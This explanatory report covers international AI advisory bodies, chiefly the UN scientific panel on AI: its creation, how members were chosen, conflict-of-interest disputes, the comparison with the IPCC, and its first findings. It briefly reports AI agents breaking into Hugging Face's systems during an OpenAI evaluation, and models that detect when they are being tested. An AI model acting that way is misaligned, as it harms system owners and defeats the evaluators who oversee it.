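# International AI governance bodies and the role of public-administration experts in advising governments

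## What expert bodies do for governments, and which ones deal with AI

Governments often have to make decisions that depend on subjects few of their own officials know in depth, such as food additive safety or future sea-level rise, so they appoint experts to help. An advisory body is a group that a government or an international organisation appoints to give it findings or recommendations, but that has no power to make decisions itself.

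Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must either act early on weak evidence or wait for solid evidence that may come too late. Since 2023, governments have created at least six international bodies to help with AI, and at least two older ones have taken up the subject.

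### Four kinds of body

These bodies fall into four kinds, based on what each is allowed to do with its conclusions. This grouping is more useful than going by their titles, which are a poor guide to what they do.

An assessment panel reviews existing research and reports what it shows, how certain it is and where experts disagree, without recommending policies. The 40 experts behind the preliminary report, called the UN AI Panel here, work this way. In the resolution that created the Panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked for one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it should inform a policy choice without recommending an option. When the Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the report in July 2026, they declined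 to recommend policies because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the two are easy to confuse. The Safety Report is a separate assessment, limited to general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots). The governments at a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned it. Some 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

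The usual model for an assessment panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988 to assess climate research for governments. Governments help define its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, while experts weigh the evidence and write the reports. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this arrangement in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

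Technical committees go further than assessment panels by making recommendations. The UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration (CEPA) has 24 members, who advise the UN's Economic and Social Council on how governments organise and run themselves. *Ensuring transparency and accountability of artificial intelligence systems in public administration* (2025) summarises the committee's April 2025 session, at which members urged the international organisation of national auditors to develop common ways of auditing governments' use of AI. In July the Council put the recommendation into a resolution. The resolution only "encourages" the auditors to act, so the recommendation remains non-binding even after passing through every stage at the UN.

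In an intergovernmental forum, governments discuss issues or negotiate with each other. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, they mostly discuss. The co-chairs write a summary afterwards, and governments do not negotiate its wording. The digital-rights group Global Partners Digital argues in *UN AI Governance* that this reduces the summary's political weight.

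A regulator makes binding decisions. The European Commission, for example, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose AI model and fine a developer that breaks EU law. None of the eight bodies in the table is a regulator.

| Body | Kind | Who created it | Whom it advises | Force of its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel | Assessment panel | UN General Assembly, 2025 | All UN member states | Findings only |
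| International AI Safety Report | Assessment panel | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | Those governments, and any others that use it | Findings only |
| CEPA | Technical committee | UN Economic and Social Council | The same Council | Recommendations, which the Council may adopt |
| EU scientific panel | Technical committee | European Commission, under the EU's AI Act of 2024 | The Commission and national regulators | Advice, including formal warnings ("qualified alerts") that the Commission must consider |
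| Network of AI safety institutes | Technical network | Governments with such institutes, 2024 | The institutes and their governments | Shared testing methods, with no power over developers |
| OECD's AI work | Forum with expert groups | OECD member governments | Members and other governments that sign up | Principles and guidance without legal force |
| Global Dialogue | Forum | UN General Assembly, 2025 | The governments taking part, and later UN reviews | A summary by the co-chairs |
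| World AI Cooperation Organization | Forum | 29 countries, 2026 | Its member states | No clear commitments as of August 2026 |

Some of these bodies fit their categories only roughly. The OECD's member governments negotiated a set of AI principles in 2019, as a forum would, but they also keep groups of experts who draft guidance. An AI safety institute, whatever its official name, is a government body that tests advanced AI models. It depends on cooperation, though it may look like a regulator. The American institute tests models before release under agreements with the developers. Tanner and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI joined in 2024, followed by Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

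The World AI Cooperation Organization is the hardest to classify because it is so new. China proposed it in 2025, and the founding members signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation. Its members include Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan but no Western country. Tanner and colleagues summarised a closed meeting of policy specialists held a week after the signing. The specialists' early, anonymous judgement was that the organisation was more an exercise in appearances than a source of commitments.

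### The path of advice

Advice reaches a decision by a series of steps, and different people control each of them.

1. Mandate. A government or an assembly of governments sets the question, the audience and the limits. The General Assembly, for instance, kept military AI out of the UN AI Panel's remit.
2. Appointment. Someone chooses the experts and checks what outside interests they have.
3. Assessment. The experts collect the research, argue about it and write down what they can agree on.
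4. Approval. Someone signs off the text. At the IPCC governments approve the summary, whereas the members of the UN AI Panel sign off their own report, and no member has to endorse every point in it.
5. Delivery. The text reaches the people who need it, preferably while they can still use it.
6. Administrative implementation. Officials turn the findings into something that their organisation can do, such as a draft rule, a budget line or a condition in a purchasing contract.
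7. Decision. A minister, a parliament or a regulator chooses, and answers for the choice.

The last two steps overlap a good deal. Officials work out what is feasible before a minister decides, then carry out the decision. Some advice never reaches a minister because an official has the authority to act on it alone.

A body can do excellent work at the assessment step and still fail later. El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, disrupts rainfall across much of the world. Severe episodes in the 1980s and 1990s led scientists to develop ways of predicting it, and forecasts for southern Africa followed. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) recounts that these forecasts did local farmers little good. They did not reach farmers in time, which is a failure of delivery. Faster delivery alone would not have solved the problem, because farmers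 also did not know how to read forecasts expressed as probabilities and many may have lacked the means to change their plans anyway, which is a failure of implementation.

Things went better on the American-affiliated Pacific islands. A centre there held regular meetings between climate modellers and the people who managed water, farming and emergencies, and the modellers adjusted their forecasts to what those people asked for. Cash and colleagues attributed much of the difference to the centre, since southern Africa had no equivalent organisation. They may be right, but the two regions differ in many other ways, including how much money their public agencies have, and a comparison of two cases cannot separate these causes.

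### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The El Niño study is part of a larger project on why decision-makers use some expert information and ignore the rest. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the project's best-known journal article, argues that information is more likely to affect action when it is at once credible, salient and legitimate. The 2002 working paper defines these qualities more fully.

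Credibility is whether users believe the information is scientifically sound. Most users cannot check this themselves, so they rely on signs such as who took part, which organisation backs the work, and whether anyone with an interest in the result helped produce it.

Information is salient if it bears on a choice that its user faces, at the right time and on the right scale. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review from the 1990s, was not salient to its main audience, the governments that had joined the UN's biodiversity treaty. They had little interest in the questions the scientists had chosen to answer, and they largely ignored the review.

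Legitimacy is whether users think the process was fair and considered their views and circumstances. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that too few scientists from those countries were involved, an objection they could make even if they accepted every number in a report.

All three qualities are matters of judgement, and people can judge the same work differently. Cash and colleagues illustrate this with studies of the aquifer under the American Great Plains. State officials find a survey by the state's own geologists credible because the geologists are good and other scientists have reviewed the work. A local landowner may find the same survey unconvincing because the geologists do not know the conditions on that land. Cash and colleagues also argue that each quality has a threshold, and that a body that falls below it on one quality cannot compensate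 with more of another. For example, more peer review does not help a report that answers the wrong question.

Measures that make expert advice more useful, credible or fair often weaken one of the other qualities. If a panel invites ministries to help set its questions, the answers will probably be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Excluding the ministries protects the panel's credibility, but the panel may then study something that nobody in government needs to know. Including more countries and interest groups makes the process fairer, but it can also make the question too broad to address any one user's problem.

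Plant breeding shows the trade-off. Scientists in conventional breeding programmes kept farmers out of their trials because they feared that involving them would make the experiments impossible to standardise. The experiments stayed credible, but the resulting crops often did not suit local conditions, taste or storage, and farmers resented not being consulted. An international maize and wheat centre in Mexico later began breeding with farmers to repair this, but in 2002 it was too soon to know the results.

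For AI, the sharpest trade-off is probably between timeliness and thorough review. Oweke notes that an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, which allows such thorough review. The UN AI Panel reports every year. Its preliminary report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would double at least ten times in a six-year cycle, and findings about what AI can do would be out of date by the time anyone read them. Annual reports are therefore more relevant to governments, but outside scientists have less time to find mistakes in them. The Panel can also issue short thematic briefs between reports, which get even less scientific scrutiny, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

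Sometimes the qualities rise together. Adding scientists from developing countries, for example, can make an assessment both fairer and more accurate if they know things the others do not. But Cash and colleagues admit they have no formula for the right balance. Their cases concern water, climate forecasts, crops and fisheries, and they do not say how to measure a threshold in advance. Other researchers have since applied the three qualities elsewhere, for example in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*. The framework is good at explaining why advice failed but much weaker at predicting whether new advice will succeed.

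### Expertise about AI and expertise about administration

Experts on AI systems do not necessarily know how a ministry works. For example, a welfare office might want to use an AI model to sort benefit claims. A computer scientist can estimate how often the model will make mistakes, whether it does worse in some languages, and how far test results will hold up in real use. But the office also needs to know which official is responsible for the system, whether the purchasing contract lets the national auditor inspect it, and how a claimant can get a wrongful refusal overturned. A specialist in public administration has seen such questions settled well and badly for other systems, and can answer them without knowing how to train a model.

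CEPA's members are examples of this second sort of expert. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Appointment of 24 members to the Committee of Experts on Public Administration* (2025) describes the careers of the people the UN Secretary-General nominated for the term ending in 2029. The nominees include Jamaica's Auditor General, a vice minister from the Brazilian ministry that manages the civil service, a former prime minister of Senegal, and a former mayor of Quito who oversaw the building of the city's metro. Many of the others are professors of public policy or public management.

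A few people advise on both public administration and AI. Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor who studies digital government, sits on CEPA and is a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. The UN AI Panel includes social scientists and a philosopher as well as computer scientists. Its members wrote in 2026 that access to AI tools does not bring equal benefits unless a country also has the data, skills, working routines and institutions to use them. A government can get technical advice from a report that experts wrote for all 193 UN member states, but the administrative advice it needs depends on its own contracts, courts, auditors and staff.

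## How governments commission an AI panel and choose its members

The UN AI Panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, began as a recommendation from another group of experts. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a temporary High-level Advisory Body on AI to examine how countries could cooperate on the technology. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a global forum for governments, according to the Panel's *FAQ*. Leila Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, writes that the group spent nearly a year identifying gaps in the international debate and concluded that the debate needed a scientific basis.

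In September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to creating an AI panel. They negotiated its form from January to August 2025, in talks led by Spain and Costa Rica. According to the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*, outside organisations had three weeks in February to send in their views, a first full draft (the "zero draft") followed on 19 March, and delegates went through it five times before the first of four revisions. The General Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025.

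### What the resolution asks for

The UN General Assembly set out the terms for both the Panel and the Global Dialogue in a four-page resolution. The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The resolution gives them no mandate to run their own experiments and no right to demand information from anyone, so they cannot assess test results that a company keeps private.

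The Panel presents its annual, non-prescriptive report at the Global Dialogue and can add thematic briefs when its members think them necessary. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs update the Assembly on their work and hear governments' views, but the resolution does not require them to act on those views.

The Assembly gave the Panel no new budget. It asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate.

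The General Assembly also kept the option of deciding whether the Panel continues, and may do so when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Governments could therefore end the Panel or rewrite its mandate well before the members' terms end in February 2029. They would have two annual reports to judge it by, since the second is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

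### What changed in the drafts

In early June 2025, the second revised draft before the UN General Assembly (Rev 2) placed few conditions on who could serve on the Panel. Negotiators added most of the Panel's current safeguards over the next twelve weeks, in Rev 3, Rev 4 and the final text.

| Subject | Rev 2 (4 June) | Rev 3 (24 June) | Rev 4 (17 July) | Adopted text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
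| Candidates' conflicts of interest | Encourages disclosure | Requires disclosure | Requires disclosure | Requires disclosure |
| Nominations by governments | "Due consideration", along with other nominations | Same as Rev 2 | No mention | "Due consideration", with no mention of other nominations |
| Most members allowed | No limit | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality and two per affiliation |
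| UN employees | No bar | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Updates to the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Donations | Voluntary | Voluntary and public | Voluntary and public | Voluntary and public |
| The Panel's future | Assembly "shall" review it | Assembly "may" decide on it | Assembly "may" decide on it | Assembly "may" decide on it |

The drafts do not record which delegation asked for which change, but a negotiator's account suggests who wanted some of them. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that they wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while developed countries opposed any channel for government influence. Rev 4 dropped the reference to government nominations and instead had the Secretary-General consider candidates from countries at "varying levels of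 technological development". The adopted text includes both that phrase and the reference to government nominations. This looks like a compromise in which the developing countries recovered something they had lost in July.

A limit by nationality stops countries with many AI researchers, above all the United States and China, from filling the Panel, and a limit by affiliation does the same for any one company or university. Rev 3 had only the nationality limit, Rev 4 had only the affiliation limit, and the final text included both.

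Protecting the Panel from technology companies was much less divisive. Oweke reports widespread agreement on it, which fits the change from encouraging disclosure to requiring it. But the new rule may be narrower in one respect, because Rev 2 mentioned "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, while every later version has "all conflicts of interest". A candidate who owns shares in an AI company might sincerely believe there is no conflict but recognise that others would perceive one. The adopted text partly makes up for this by mentioning interests that "may affect impartiality or independence".

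The exclusion of military AI also broadened from draft to draft. In Rev 2 it appeared only in a description of the Compact. Rev 3 applied it to the resolution itself, and Rev 4 extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, so the experts could not take up the subject on their own initiative. The public statements made at the adoption do not show who wanted the broader exclusion.

The zero draft would have had the Panel assess AI's "capabilities" as well as its opportunities, risks and impacts, but the word was gone by Rev 2. The Panel's first report assesses capabilities anyway, since it is hard to discuss a system's risks without describing what the system can do.

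When the Assembly adopted the resolution, both camps claimed some success. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus and pointed to the EU's insistence on scientific independence, according to the UN's account of the meeting. Iraq's representative, speaking for the developing countries, said that they had shown "considerable flexibility" but that nobody should mistake this for giving up their main priorities, which included help in building AI skills and institutions.

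### A panel that writes its own rules

The dispute over government influence also explains why the resolution contains no rules of procedure. The developing countries wanted governments to have at least a loose means of guiding the Panel's administration, and the developed countries refused. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text "out of political expediency", in Oweke's words. Oweke took part on one side of these talks, and a European negotiator might describe them differently.

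*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a University of Oxford paper, had proposed an advisory council of 40 governments to provide political legitimacy, a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts to provide the science, and four working groups. The Assembly instead chose a body of 40 experts with no council.

This leaves the Panel to make decisions that governments make elsewhere. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, how reports are prepared and how decisions are made, and a smaller bureau applies them. At the UN AI Panel, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to both set and apply the rules. They have to do so quickly, with colleagues who meet mostly online and most of whom, as Oweke points out, do not know how the UN works.

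Letting the panel's scientists write its rules keeps politicians from designing a procedure that suits them, but it also means the scientists write the conflict-of-interest rules they must follow. Publishing the rules would at least let outsiders check them. In February 2026, the United Kingdom's representative urged the new members to agree on how to write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and then to publish those procedures.

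### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The Secretary-General opened applications on 25 September 2025 and closed them on 31 October. He sought specialists in core AI fields such as machine learning and robotics, in applications such as health and climate, and in ethics, governance and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for every place. Applicants had to disclose any conflicts of interest as part of their nomination.

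According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's education and culture agency UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which reports to the Secretary-General. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's page lists the criteria as expertise first, then a mix of disciplines, regions, sexes and levels of development, with due consideration to governments' nominees. The page includes no shortlist, scores or reasons for individual choices, so an outsider cannot tell how often a government's backing decided between two good candidates.

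On 4 February 2026 Guterres told journalists that the names of 40 candidates would go to the General Assembly, as UN News (2026) reported. The Assembly appointed all 40 candidates eight days later. The members, 19 women and 21 men, come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, the most the resolution permits.

A member's nationality is an imperfect guide to whose experience they bring. The short biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* show that at least seven of the 40 members hold posts at American universities, although only two sit on the panel as Americans. Iran's member teaches at Carnegie Mellon and Senegal's at Princeton, for example. Egypt's teaches in Zürich, Nigeria's in Canada and Burkina Faso's in Luxembourg. Many of them still work on problems that matter in their home countries, and the member from Burkina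 Faso co-founded an AI centre at a university there. But a panel with a good balance of nationalities can still draw heavily on the universities of a few rich countries.

### The vote of February 2026

The resolution had passed without a vote, and the appointment of the members might have too, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. The appointment passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel, as did Russia and China, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

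The United States could also have demanded a vote in August, when the Assembly created the Panel, but the resolution on AI passed by consensus. That same day, the American representative demanded a vote on a different resolution, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

In February, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, described the Panel as a "significant overreach" by the UN, which she urged to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying "to regulate or stifle" new technologies. She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

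Her objection about regulation does not fit the Panel well, because the Panel can only report findings. The worry about authoritarian influence is harder to dismiss in general, but members from Russia and China hold three of the 40 seats, and governments do not approve the Panel's text. Her complaint about transparency is stronger, because the UN published its criteria and the number of applicants but gave little explanation for choosing these 40 people.

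Other governments mostly answered by defending the Panel's purpose. According to the UN's account, Uruguay's representative said on behalf of the developing countries that they had long sought a fair part in shaping AI governance and regretted the vote. Mexico's representative came closest to answering Lovelace on the selection, praising its "profound sense of reflection and diligence". Spain's representative argued that AI makes countries interdependent in ways that no state can govern alone.

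Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, the expert whom Russia had nominated, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. His biography on the Panel's website confirms that he is a managing director at Sberbank, responsible for "human-centric AI", and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could only register its objection to him by abstaining on all 40 experts.

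The American vote did not stop the appointments, but it may make the Panel's work harder. According to the Panel, American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the Panel depends on research that others have published. Its members cannot compel American companies or agencies to help them, and the American government, which could encourage cooperation, has said that the Panel should not exist in its present form.

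### Members who work for AI companies

Four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. The resolution's limits don't prevent this, because the four work for different companies and count as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian. With a limit of two members per company, every member of the panel could in principle be a company employee.

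There is a reasonable case for including some company employees, because companies carry out much of the research on advanced AI and the people who build the systems know things about them that an outside academic may not. But an employee may find it hard to support a conclusion that would cost the employer money. Oweke adds that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. Four people out of 40 probably cannot block a finding, because no member has to endorse every point of a report, but they could still argue for gentler wording in closed meetings.

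The EU has a stricter rule for its own scientific panel. The regulation that governs the panel states that its experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models (EU, 2025). None of the four could easily meet that standard. The rule makes sense for the EU's panel, whose experts can issue formal warnings about a particular company's model, but the UN AI Panel also discusses individual companies. Its first thematic brief, released in September 2026, was about AI agents that broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating the agents.

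### Disclosure, donors and staff

A week after the Panel published its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden responded with *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They considered independence from industry and independence from states separately, and found the Panel's account of both inadequate. They wrote that they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt the integrity of the Panel's prominent members, but objected that readers had no means of checking whether the Panel was independent.

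Tucker and colleagues make a well-founded argument about personal interests. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their service, but it does not require the disclosures to be published. It also does not specify who should examine them or when a member with a conflict should withdraw. The report contained no individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues point out that practice elsewhere varies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee review them in confidence. They recommend that the UN AI Panel publish its members' declarations in full and set up a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw.

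Money raises a similar problem. The Assembly provided no new budget, so the Panel relies on donors. The preliminary report published by the United Nations names four: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund with money from the technology industry. The report acknowledges that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them, but does not say how much each gave, whether in cash or in kind, or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues would prefer to pool donations so that nobody could connect one government's money to one piece of work.

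The question of donors came up again in September 2026, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies the Panel assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Financial ties do not prove that anyone altered a finding, but the Panel could have answered such a report more easily if it had already published the amounts and conditions of donations and its members' interests.

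The secretariat, the staff who support the experts, is a third point of contact. Oweke writes that governments wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and donations. Governments were also unwilling to give the job to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so the resolution calls for staff from across the UN system. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO among others. The office, ITU and UNESCO had also reviewed the candidates.

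As a precaution, the three people from the United Nations University who helped edit and draft the preliminary report answered to the Panel on the report's substance and wording, and to the university only on administrative matters. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN, but not their roles or whom they answered to. Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation between the scientific work and an office with its own policy aims.

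Their criticism goes too far on the Panel's independence from states. They wrote that it was unclear whether the Panel sets its own agenda, or whether governments could filter what it publishes, as they do at the IPCC. But the resolution does not require government approval, and it lets the members decide when to issue a brief. The preliminary report states that the Panel had full discretion over the report's content, and that each member has the formal status of a UN "expert on mission" and has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

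*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a September press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. Although the press release does not mention the critique, these statements address its worry about filtering but not its worry about interests and money.

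No promise can fully remove governments' influence over the Panel. Governments nominated some of its members, appointed all of them and may decide in 2027 whether the Panel continues. Several members also have government roles at home. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Such members may be more useful to governments because they know what officials need, but they may also be less willing to embarrass them.

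The critics and their publisher disclosed connections of their own. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the High-level Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The critics want roughly the same openness from the Panel, so that readers can weigh its work with such connections in mind.

### How two other assessments choose their experts

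The IPCC gives governments a larger and more permanent role than the UN AI Panel does. Its member governments meet in plenary and elect the scientists who lead it. Those scientists choose each report's authors, mostly from people whom governments and accredited organisations have nominated. A government that dislikes how the IPCC works can raise the matter at the next plenary. Governments can give the UN AI Panel's co-chairs their views, but they will have no formal chance to change the arrangement until the 2027 review, unless the Assembly reopens it sooner.

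For the International AI Safety Report, each government picked its own nominee to the advisory panel. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*, France sent its national coordinator for AI, Ireland sent a deputy head of its research agency, and India sent a professor, Balaraman Ravindran. This method avoids a vote on one long list and lets a government put an official on the advisory panel without giving that official control of the text. But only about 30 countries had a place, compared with the 193 that could vote on the UN AI Panel.

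The Safety Report has also depended on one government for its staff. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* records that British officials ran the secretariat from inside the country's AI Safety Institute when the interim edition came out in 2024. Nothing in the UN arrangement is tied as closely to a single state.

Despite these different routes, Ravindran and Bengio each have a place in both assessments. If the two assessments reach the same conclusion about a risk, a government should probably give that agreement somewhat less weight than it would give to agreement between two groups with no members in common.

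## How a panel turns research into an agreed assessment

Experts write an assessment by judging how far to trust the published research and looking for wording that colleagues with different opinions can accept. How much a government should rely on that wording depends on who checked it and what the experts meant by words such as "likely".

The IPCC has a longer and better documented procedure than any of the AI bodies. Its latest physical science report, *Climate Change 2021*, shows what the full procedure involves.

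### The IPCC's route from papers to text

Work on the report began in 2017 with a scoping meeting, where experts drafted a chapter outline for governments to approve. The outline set the topics the authors had to cover. The IPCC's bureau then chose 234 authors from 66 countries, who cited more than 14,000 papers and other sources.

Each IPCC chapter team sends a first draft to outside experts, revises it, and sends a second draft to experts and governments. For the 2021 report, reviewers made about 23,000 comments on the first draft and 51,000 on the second, and governments added some 3,000 on the final one, for a total of 78,007. The authors have to answer the comments in writing, and review editors who do not write the chapter check that they have taken each comment seriously. The IPCC publishes the comments and replies afterwards, so an outsider who doubts a sentence can look up whether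 a reviewer objected to it and why the authors kept it.

The panel's authors discuss disputed points rather than vote on them. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes repeated meetings with time set aside for argument. If the authors still disagree at the end, they can set out the competing interpretations or state a lower level of certainty. A vote would be quicker, but readers would learn only that most authors preferred one sentence to another.

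This process takes years. The report came out in August 2021 and covered only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January that year, so its newest evidence was at least six months old. That delay has little effect on an estimate of how much the planet has warmed since the nineteenth century.

### How the IPCC states certainty

Chapter teams on different subjects need to mean the same thing by the same words. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's rules for this, which use two separate scales.

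The confidence scale describes how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement on the finding as low, medium or high. They then use the two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Robust evidence with high agreement belongs at the top of the scale, and limited evidence with low agreement at the bottom. No formula covers the combinations in between, so two careful teams could choose neighbouring levels for the same pair of ratings.

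The likelihood scale gives the probability that something is true or will happen. Authors normally use it only when they have high confidence and a way to quantify the probability, such as a statistical analysis or a structured survey of experts.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
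| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

One of the central findings of the 2021 report uses both scales. The report gives a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C, with high confidence, for climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. "Likely" means there is at least a 66% chance that the true figure lies in that range, and "high confidence" means there are good grounds for saying so. A hurried reader could easily miss that this leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the figure lies outside the range.

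Readers misunderstand these words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. The answers were too close to 50%. Volunteers took "very likely" to mean well below 90% and "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the IPCC intended. Some made the same mistake even with the IPCC's conversion table in front of them. The answers also varied with volunteers' politics and their beliefs about climate change.

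When the experimenters printed the percentages beside the words, the volunteers' answers moved closer to the intended meaning, whatever their politics. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports much the same pattern from a repeat of the work in 24 countries and 17 languages. The volunteers were members of the public, and officials who read assessments for a living may do better. But adding a number takes almost no effort, and it seems unwise for an AI panel to leave it out when it has one.

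### The UN AI Panel's first report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had far less time. Its members first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and published their preliminary report 120 days later, on 1 July. In between, they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report mentions no outside review, and the panel describes it as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts.

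The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This was probably the only workable rule for 40 people from different disciplines with four months to write. But because the report records no individual dissent, readers cannot tell whether all 40 members supported a given sentence or only 25 did. In the disclaimer, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

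There are other signs of haste. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The economics chapter puts the figure at roughly 60%, applies it to the United States, and uses 1940 as the baseline. Neither version would seriously mislead a government, but an outside reviewer would probably have noticed the difference.

#### What the Panel found

The Panel's main conclusion is that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning, the best models answered 36% of questions correctly in 2023 and around 95% in 2026. The tests are also becoming less informative because some models have memorised the answers, some score too close to full marks for the tests to distinguish between them, and some can detect that they are being tested. Developers design most of the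 safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

The members found the strongest evidence of benefits for tools with one well-defined job, in places that already had the staff and services to act on the results. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening prevented blindness because an existing network of clinics ensured that patients received treatment. The design of a tool can also matter a great deal. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, and those with a tutoring version that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while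 guided hints reduced this harm.

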